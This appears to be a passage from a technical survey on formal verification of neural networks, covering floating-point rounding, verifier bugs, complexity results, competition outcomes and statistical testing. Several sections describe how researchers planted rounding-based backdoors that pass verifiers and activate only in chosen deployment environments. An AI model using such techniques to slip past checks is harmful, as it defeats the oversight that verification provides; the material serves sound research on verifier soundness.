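In exact arithmetic the constants cancel, so q equals h and the proof that q(x) ≤ 1 is valid. The common 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 (16,777,217) to 16,777,216. The outer bracket then evaluates to 0 instead of 1, and the computed value of q(0) is 2. The proof does not account for this rounding, so it does not apply to the function the computer evaluates.

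Zombori and colleagues used the same cancellation to make MIPVerify give wrong results. Like the network, MIPVerify computes in floating point, but its solver may add numbers in a different order. Their network contains a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2^53. If the network adds the 1 last, it gets the correct answer, 1. A solver that adds the 1 to ω first loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, so it misses any network behavior that depends on this unit. In every setting they tried, with three different solvers, MIPVerify reported that the network was robust when it was not.

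They then attached the construction to a digit classifier as a backdoor that changes the classifier's behaviour when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. The extended network passed verification, as the original had. Weights as large as 2^54 would look suspicious, but spreading their effect over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights still fooled all three solvers in more than 92 percent of cases. Very small random changes to the weights disable this attack, though the researchers expect that others are possible.

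A verifier can keep careful track of rounding and still go wrong if it assumes the wrong order of operations. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with 64-bit numbers:

| Order of addition | Computed result | Bounds that allow for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

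If the verifier assumes the order in the bottom row but the deployed network uses the one in the top row, the network's actual result lies outside the proved bounds. Szász and colleagues built on this at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, where they presented backdoors that respond to the computing environment. One part of the network detects whether it is running in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, or in which order the hardware adds, and switches on the malicious behaviour only in the chosen environment. The network can therefore behave well on the machine used for verification and badly on the one where it is deployed.

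The order of operations is often outside the user's control. According to *TAO* (2025), results vary because parallel hardware adds numbers in different orders, software merges several operations into one, and work is scheduled differently between runs. Developers can remove this variation, but doing so takes considerable engineering effort and makes the computation considerably slower.

Rounding can also break a property by accident. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a pair of 32-bit inputs for which it does. An input of 15 produces 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 produces 0.93749994. A lender's network that ended in this function could be proved monotonic in exact arithmetic and still give a slightly lower score to an applicant with a slightly higher income.

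### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard attacked networks that had no planted weaknesses. They took pictures that MIPVerify had proved robust and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the altered picture that came closest to changing the network's answer, and made random changes of about 0.0000002 to its pixels to try to make rounding errors change the answer. They tried 32 pictures from each of two data sets on five standard ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded for 25 of the 32 with the fastest but least precise method on a graphics processor, and for between 6 and 16 with each of the other methods.

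Because a complete verifier has no margin for error, it can prove robustness for inputs so close to the limit that rounding decides the answer. CROWN is less exposed to this problem because its looser bounds fail before that point. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the dimmed ones. The looser bounds don't protect against an attacker who also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN declared robust, yet all five implementations produced misclassifications.

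Murray also tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally proved correct. It computes with exact fractions, so neither bugs nor its own rounding could explain a false certificate. For networks run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations between roughly 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test pictures found none at the distances in the table above. Murray then added a bias of a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, Murray found another picture within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the clothing and photograph networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

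The danger from rounding error depends on where the network comes from. A developer who verifies a network they trained can expect rounding to matter only in borderline cases, although the proof itself does not guarantee this. A regulator who verifies a network supplied by somebody else cannot assume the same. Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly larger neighbourhood than necessary as a safety margin, because whoever chooses the weights can make the rounding error as large as they like.

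### Bugs in verifiers

Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can contain mistakes. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody knows the right answers to the hardest questions, so a false proof can look like a success.

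Their benchmark includes questions whose answer is known to be "no". They trained 26 small networks to make a mistake at chosen points and to answer correctly at any other point an attack could find. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Other questions have no planted counterexample, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

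| Verifier | False proofs, out of 206 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

(The counts follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues give. The last two tools could not process the 20 questions about vision transformers.)

The ten false proofs by α,β-CROWN and the ten by NeuralSAT were for the same questions. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated the windows in an average-pooling layer as if they never overlapped and computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the mistake, but before then, anyone comparing the two verifiers on these questions would have found that they agreed. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

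A perfect score on SoundnessBench is weak evidence of soundness, because its networks are tiny and cover only a few kinds of layer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) discloses that every SoundnessBench instance used in the competition has a counterexample. This gives up the precaution of mixing in other questions, but a tool that reports a proof for one of these instances still almost certainly has a bug.

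### Deciding when a counterexample counts

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Rounding makes it hard to tell whether a counterexample is valid.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the claim that h(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 1 to 2 is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 0.9999 would count as a counterexample because h(0.9999) = 0.0001. The rules could therefore accept a proof of the claim from one tool and a counterexample from another.

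Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with one fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points. If the output is within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but no other tool loses any. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so the competition judges proofs about real-number networks by the output of one floating-point implementation.

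### Proofs about the rounded network

The direct way to handle rounding is to include it in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a bound on the difference between the rounded and exact scores anywhere in the neighbourhood. The top score must then lead by enough to cover both the change allowed by the Lipschitz constant and the rounding error. On the digits, this lowers the share of pictures both correct and proved robust only slightly, from 95.40 to 95.17 percent. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, or to 27.52 percent if the certifier may also use measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. The certifier rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found, but it can't certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which people often use to save memory.

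An older verifier, ERAN, also allows for rounding but loses far more proofs by doing so. In its 32-bit mode, it proved robustness for at most 0.02 percent of pictures in four of the five image collections that Murray tried. Most other well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume exact arithmetic.

One could instead translate the network into a C program and check it with a software verifier, which models floating-point numbers bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such verifiers on 912 programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, an incorrect one on 3 percent, and none on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

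Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If weights and intermediate values may only be multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the computer can recover each exact result by rounding to the nearest permitted value. The proof then applies to the function that the deployed network computes. The drawback is that researchers know less about how to train such coarse networks to be robust. For networks that stay in floating point, Szász has announced a verifier designed to give bounds that hold for every order of addition.

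### Checking the verifier

To guard against bugs, a verifier can write down its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For h on the right-hand half, the certificate would list four facts (y₁ = x + 1, y₂ = x, y₃ ≤ x/2 and x ≥ 0) and the multiples of them that add up to h ≤ 1. The checker confirms each fact, does the addition and checks that the two halves cover the whole range. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or the slopes, so a mistake in that search cannot produce a false proof that passes. The checker must still read the network correctly, including details such as overlapping pooling windows.

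Researchers have built a checker of this kind for Marabou's certificates and formally verified it. Zhou and colleagues note that such certificates are tied to a particular verifier, so they cannot be used to check results from the many tools that do not produce them.

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) verifies part of a verifier, VERAPAK, in advance. VERAPAK divides the input range into boxes and passes each box to other programs, which try to prove the property or find a counterexample. If the dividing code lost a box, VERAPAK could report a proof without having examined every input. If it kept dividing a box that no program could settle, as interval arithmetic would with h near 0, it would never stop. Davis and colleagues modelled this code in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that the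 boxes always cover the original range and that the process ends. The proof assumes that the other programs are sound.

Rounding is a problem here too. The Dafny model uses real numbers because floating-point proofs were too hard for the solver, but VERAPAK itself is written in Python and rounds. The algorithm computes the upper edge of one box and the lower edge of the next with different sums, so the two may not match after rounding. Davis and colleagues therefore run the Python code on many generated inputs and check that the results satisfy the conditions proved in Dafny. These tests can reveal a mismatch between the model and the program but cannot prove that there is none.

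## Why proofs stay out of reach for large networks

The proof that h(x) ≤ 1 split one unit into two cases. A verifier that has to split k units may face 2^k cases, or about a quadrillion when k = 50. Good verifiers settle many questions with far fewer cases, but nobody knows a method that always does, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that one exists.

### How a logic problem becomes a network

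The argument starts from 3-SAT, a problem about variables that are each true or false. A formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. For example,

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

is true when a is true and b and c are false. 3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that an assignment is quick to check, and that a fast way of finding one would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

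Katz and colleagues showed in their 2017 paper on Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too, by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version that is easy to follow. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Four ReLU units per input compute

T(a) = 2·ReLU(a − ½) − 2·ReLU(a − 1)

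F(a) = 2·ReLU(½ − a) − 2·ReLU(−a).

T(a) is 1 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, and F(a) is the reverse. The network computes T(a) + T(b) + T(c) for the first clause above and F(a) + F(b) + T(c) for the second. Two more units per clause cap each sum s at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The network's output is the sum of these capped values over all clauses.

| a | b | c | First clause | Second clause | Output |
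|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, because T(a) is positive only if a is above ½, and F(a) only if a is below ½. With m clauses, the output therefore reaches m if some assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. Proving that the output is at most m − 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1 is thus equivalent to proving that the formula has no solution, so a fast complete verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

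Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample is short and quick to check, but nobody knows how to write an equally short certificate for every true property, and the certificates that verifiers produce can grow with the number of cases they check.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

NP-completeness applies to methods that must answer every question, including the hardest, so it does not determine how hard a particular network is to verify. Interval arithmetic proved the bound for the network k in one pass, and a network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant takes milliseconds to check.

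Small networks can be easy to verify even when they are built from 3-SAT formulas. The 2026 verification competition included 100 such networks, built from formulas with 2 to 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, yet Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100 networks, with a limit of roughly 100 seconds each.

Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian which suggests that hard-to-verify networks are not just rare accidents that a little noise in the weights would remove. Even if random noise changes every weight and bias of a network, no sound and complete verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The starting networks may still be artificial, though, so the result does not show that networks produced by ordinary training are hard to verify.

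According to Wurm, proving that two ReLU networks agree on every input, or that a network is monotone, is as hard in the worst case as proving an ordinary property. Checking whether a network contains a backdoor is probably harder, even when the trigger can use only a fixed set of values. The verifier has to find one trigger that works on all inputs, and testing each candidate is itself a verification problem.

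### Few inputs, rounded numbers and repeated steps

A program can verify a network by checking its linear pieces one at a time. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which limits how many pieces they can have. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. With two layers and 1,000 hidden units, each additional input can multiply the number of pieces by 1,000.

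A better method would confine the effect of d to a separate factor, for example 2^d times a fixed power of n. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that no such method exists even for two-layer networks, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. They turned the problem of finding a clique, which is a set of k points in a graph that are all connected to one another, into the problem of verifying a ReLU network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. A method of this kind would therefore also find cliques much faster than researchers think possible. This result is called W[1]-hardness. Verification is also NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete even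 for networks with at most four units in any layer.

These results assume exact arithmetic. Proving properties of the network as a computer actually runs it, with rounding, is probably harder still. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found verification under finite-precision arithmetic to be PSPACE-complete when the specification concerns the numbers' binary digits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also includes much harder problems.

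Bournez and colleagues studied networks that receive their own output as their next input, as happens when a controller steers a vehicle step by step. Their question is whether some permitted starting point ever leads to a forbidden output. The answer depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of strokes, so 1,000 steps take 1,000 symbols | NP-complete |
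| Written in binary digits, so 1,000 steps take ten symbols | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

NEXP-complete problems provably have no fast method. An undecidable problem has no method at all that always gives the right answer.

In their proof, Bournez and colleagues build a four-unit-wide ReLU network that imitates any given computer program. The network stores the program's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a single number in base 4, with each 0 written as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. An infinite string that begins with 0 becomes a number between 1/3 and 1/2, and one that begins with 1 becomes a number between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges leaves room for a continuous function, the only kind a ReLU network can compute, to rise from 0 to 1. Ordinary binary has no such gap, so reading the first digit would require a sudden jump. Another of the network's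 four values permanently flags any starting point that does not encode a valid string. Determining whether the network ever reaches a certain output then amounts to determining whether a program ever stops, which Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

Undecidability here requires numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle: one could run the computer until a state repeats. But there may be far too many states for this to help.

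### The refuted hypothesis

Results such as NP-completeness do not establish how slow the best method must be. To estimate that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the two computer scientists' blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm's exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both refutations come with computer-checked proofs.

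Less than eight weeks earlier, Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to argue that checking every linear piece is essentially the best possible method. That argument has lost its support, but most of the other results have not:

| Result | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|
| ReLU verification is NP-complete | Stands, because the new algorithm is still far slower than any fixed power of n |
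| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | Stands, but the assumption that gives it force no longer follows from the hypothesis |
| For a fixed number of layers, the running time must grow like n to a multiple of d | Lost its support |
| Unlimited repetition is undecidable | Stands, because it needs no unproved assumption |

The old reason for ruling out a method much better than checking every piece no longer holds. But nobody has shown that such a method exists, so the lower bound may still be true.

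The refutation does not make verifiers faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### A proof modelled on Gödel's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adversarial prompt when attackers can adapt. The proof follows Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats guardrails as such a set of rules and argues that some prompt will always get past them. NIST concludes that developers should keep monitoring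 and updating their systems instead of securing them once.

Gödel's argument does not rule out a proof about one fixed network on a finite set of inputs, because the argument depends on infinitely many statements. In principle, somebody could prove any true claim about whether the network meets its specification on those inputs by running it on each one and checking the output. Verifiers have also proved many properties of fixed networks, including 139 about ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition, and some of these hold for infinitely many inputs.

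A finite set of inputs can still be too large to check one by one. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If each number can stay the same or change by one step in either direction, there are about 3^3072 possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. Verifiers therefore need bounds that cover all of them at once, and such bounds are hard to obtain for large networks for several reasons.

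### Unsettled units and loose bounds

A verifier may have to split only the unsettled units, those whose input can change sign. How many there are depends on the weights, the size of the input region and the quality of the bounds, so two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly. For example, a unit that is always on passes its input z through unchanged. One can replace it with

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c,

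which also equals z for every z. If z can fall on either side of c, this puts two unsettled units where there were none. A competition benchmark called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify by unsettling their units while preserving what they compute.

The bounds get looser in deeper layers, so they leave more units that could be either active or inactive. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as independent and gets −4 to 4. Repeating this pair of layers ten times makes the interval 1,024 times too wide.

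They saw the same effect in digit classifiers when they replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals. The new bounds matched the original ones almost exactly with two layers, but differed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. They are still sound, but bounds that are too loose by hundreds can hardly prove anything about a classifier's scores.

### The convex relaxation barrier

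Even the best lines give only h ≤ 2, although the true maximum of h is 1. The lower lines y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and the upper line form a triangle around the graph of a ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex set (a set without dents or holes) that contains the graph, so no other convex relaxation of a single unit can be tighter. With these triangles, h can still reach 2, so no method that relaxes each unit separately, without splitting, can prove a tighter bound. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

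One way to avoid this problem is to relax several units together. The smallest convex set containing the joint behaviour of all three units would give exactly h ≤ 1, because a linear expression such as y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ has the same maximum on that set as on the behaviour itself. But computing such a set for a whole network is as hard as the original problem. In practice, α,β-CROWN adds a limited number of cutting planes, which are constraints that link units, and splits the units that remain unsettled.

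### Attention layers

Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers compute how much each position in the input should draw on every other. In a ReLU network, a layer multiplies unknown values by known weights, a linear step that needs no relaxation. An attention layer also multiplies unknown values by each other. Suppose u and v each lie between −1 and 1. A verifier that uses only these ranges can bound their product only between −1 and 1, even if u and v are always equal and their product is therefore never negative. The layer then applies softmax, which uses exponentials and a division, and multiplies the result by further unknown values. The number of these products grows with the square of the number of positions.

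Bournez and colleagues note that for smooth activation functions such as tanh, whether an exact verifier can exist depends on contested hypotheses. If the verifier is allowed a small tolerance, the problem becomes NP-complete for networks six units wide, including those that use GELU, a common activation function in transformers.

### Using more than one graphics processor

Memory is another limit. Standard verifiers keep the network and the coefficients of its bounds on a single graphics processor. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needed about 27 gigabytes, although its weights took up only four. They tried two ways of spreading the work over two processors:

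| Method | What each processor stores | Saving in peak memory | Effect on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Half the weights and half the bound coefficients | About 50% | Much looser in deep networks |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | Half the weights, plus one complete layer at a time | 34–39% on wide networks | None |

Tensor parallelism produced looser bounds in the six-layer digit classifier because it used intervals to avoid extra communication between the processors. The other method completed a branch-and-bound proof for a large image network. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes of the individual units took more memory than the weights, and neither method addresses this.

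More hardware allows larger networks to fit in memory but does little about the number of cases. If each additional split doubles the cases, doubling the number of processors allows only one more split in the same time.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The 2026 competition lists 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 questions, up from seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks in 2025. Ladner and colleagues give overall results for the regular track's 24 benchmarks, which contain 3,373 questions. A tool solves a question by giving a proof or a counterexample within the time limit.

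| Tool | Solved | Share | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 7.5% | 955 |

The last column includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes some of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The other tools together had 180 such results, and five tools had none.

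The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 93.8 percent of the questions, but this overstates how easy verification is. Almost a third of the questions come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). The two leading tools solved all of these, and α,β-CROWN solved 90.9 percent of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, looks for a counterexample, computes bounds and never splits. It solved nearly half of the questions, so many of them can be solved without advanced methods.

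Vibecheck came second with a score of 2,278.6, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, write it in two months. Vibecheck combines known methods with a possibly new branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. AI can evidently shorten the work of building a verifier, but this does not change how the number of cases grows. A verifier written by AI also needs the same soundness checks as any other.

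### Why parameter count does not set the difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but it solved only 123 of 200 questions on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
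| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

The comparison between VGG16 and the transformers is not a controlled experiment. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, and tools had 12 times as long for each VGG16 question as for each transformer question. For the transformers, the developers of α,β-CROWN had removed questions that a simple method could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample. They had also made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced one kind of layer with another that is easier to verify. Still, the results show that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network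 is to verify. The results for the lattice networks also support this, since some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters but all have only two inputs. On the traffic-sign networks, which are much smaller than VGG16, no tool proved anything, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples.

One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The selection had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof. ACT's score is weak evidence because the tool gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and because Marabou's perfect result on vision transformers in 2023 turned out to be unsound.

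Training a network to be verifiable reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions covering six image networks trained this way, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 questions, or 5 percent, unanswered. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255, widening the layers raised the share of unanswered questions from 6.6 to 14.3 percent.

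### The distance to language models

Current language models are much larger than anything in the competition. Kimi K2, released by Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 14 million times as many as one of the vision transformers. Parameter count alone does not rule out a proof, but language models also have dozens of attention layers, while the competition's transformers had two or three.

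The competition's safeNLP benchmark includes a language task but doesn't require verifying a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A small network with 128 hidden units then sorts the sentences into two classes, such as questions about whether the speaker is a robot and other questions. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a new rewording that the language model places outside the box.

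Generating text makes verification harder still because the network runs many times per answer. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each token as input for the next step. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from and a verifier cannot rule out any of them at any step, ten steps lead to 10^50 possible continuations, each giving a different input to the next pass through the network.

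## What a sample of tests establishes

Anyone with access to a language model with a trillion parameters can run it and judge its answers, even though nobody can yet prove much about it. Testing treats the model as a black box, so attention layers and unsettled units don't affect the statistics. The result is an upper bound on how often the model fails, which can be derived in a few lines.

### Tests without a failure

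Suppose that a model fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and that a tester draws n inputs at random from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them pass is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is just under 5 percent. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, unless the sample was unusually lucky. For any other n, the limit is the p that makes the probability exactly 5 percent:

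(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 percent upper confidence bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n for large n. At 99 percent confidence it is about 4.6/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

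The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so the same 30,000 tests are enough whether a model can receive a million different inputs or more than there are atoms in the universe.

### Tests with failures

If k of the n tests fail, the upper limit is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 percent:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

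C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, so the formula gives the same bound as before.

| Failures seen | Upper limit after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 63,000 |
| 10 | 1.69% | 169,600 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval adds a lower limit, the value of p at which k or more failures would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper limit also uses 2.5 percent, which keeps the total risk of error at 5 percent. For three failures in 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.87 percent.

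The tester must fix n in advance. A tester who plans 30,000 tests, sees a failure and carries on to 47,400 gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false limit above 5 percent.

### A false claim that tests usually miss

The tent function h reaches 1 at x = 0, so the claim that h(x) ≤ 0.999 is false. It fails only for inputs within 0.001 of zero, which make up one input in 2,000 if the inputs are spread evenly from −2 to 2. As with the errors of the spiked network s, a thousand random tests miss all of these inputs with probability (1 − 1/2000)^1000, or about 61 percent. The tester's limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate would still be correct, because the true rate is 0.05 percent.

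A verifier that splits the range at zero immediately finds the counterexample h(0) = 1, while the tester needs about 6,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding a violation. A thousand random tests also usually fail to distinguish the true claim that h(x) ≤ 1 from the false claim that h(x) ≤ 0.99999, because they find no violation of the false claim 99.5 percent of the time.

### One failure in a billion

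Three billion tests are too many to run on most safety-critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. The table gives the expected wait for one failure, but one failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

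| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing can be much faster than use if the system receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 16 months of testing. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. A person or program also has to judge every answer.

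Extrapolating from bugs already fixed does not help much either. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked how strongly an observer should believe in a program after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of another t hours without failure is

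t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that before the testing began.

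The targets are strict but reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10 percent chance of at least one over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

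Neural networks rarely come close to these levels of reliability. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned models because the models lack specifications and their training process is complex. In their experience, failures are too easy to find. If a model fails once in a thousand inputs, a few thousand tests will reveal the problem, so it hardly matters that nobody could have confirmed a failure rate of one in a billion.

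### Test miles for self-driving cars

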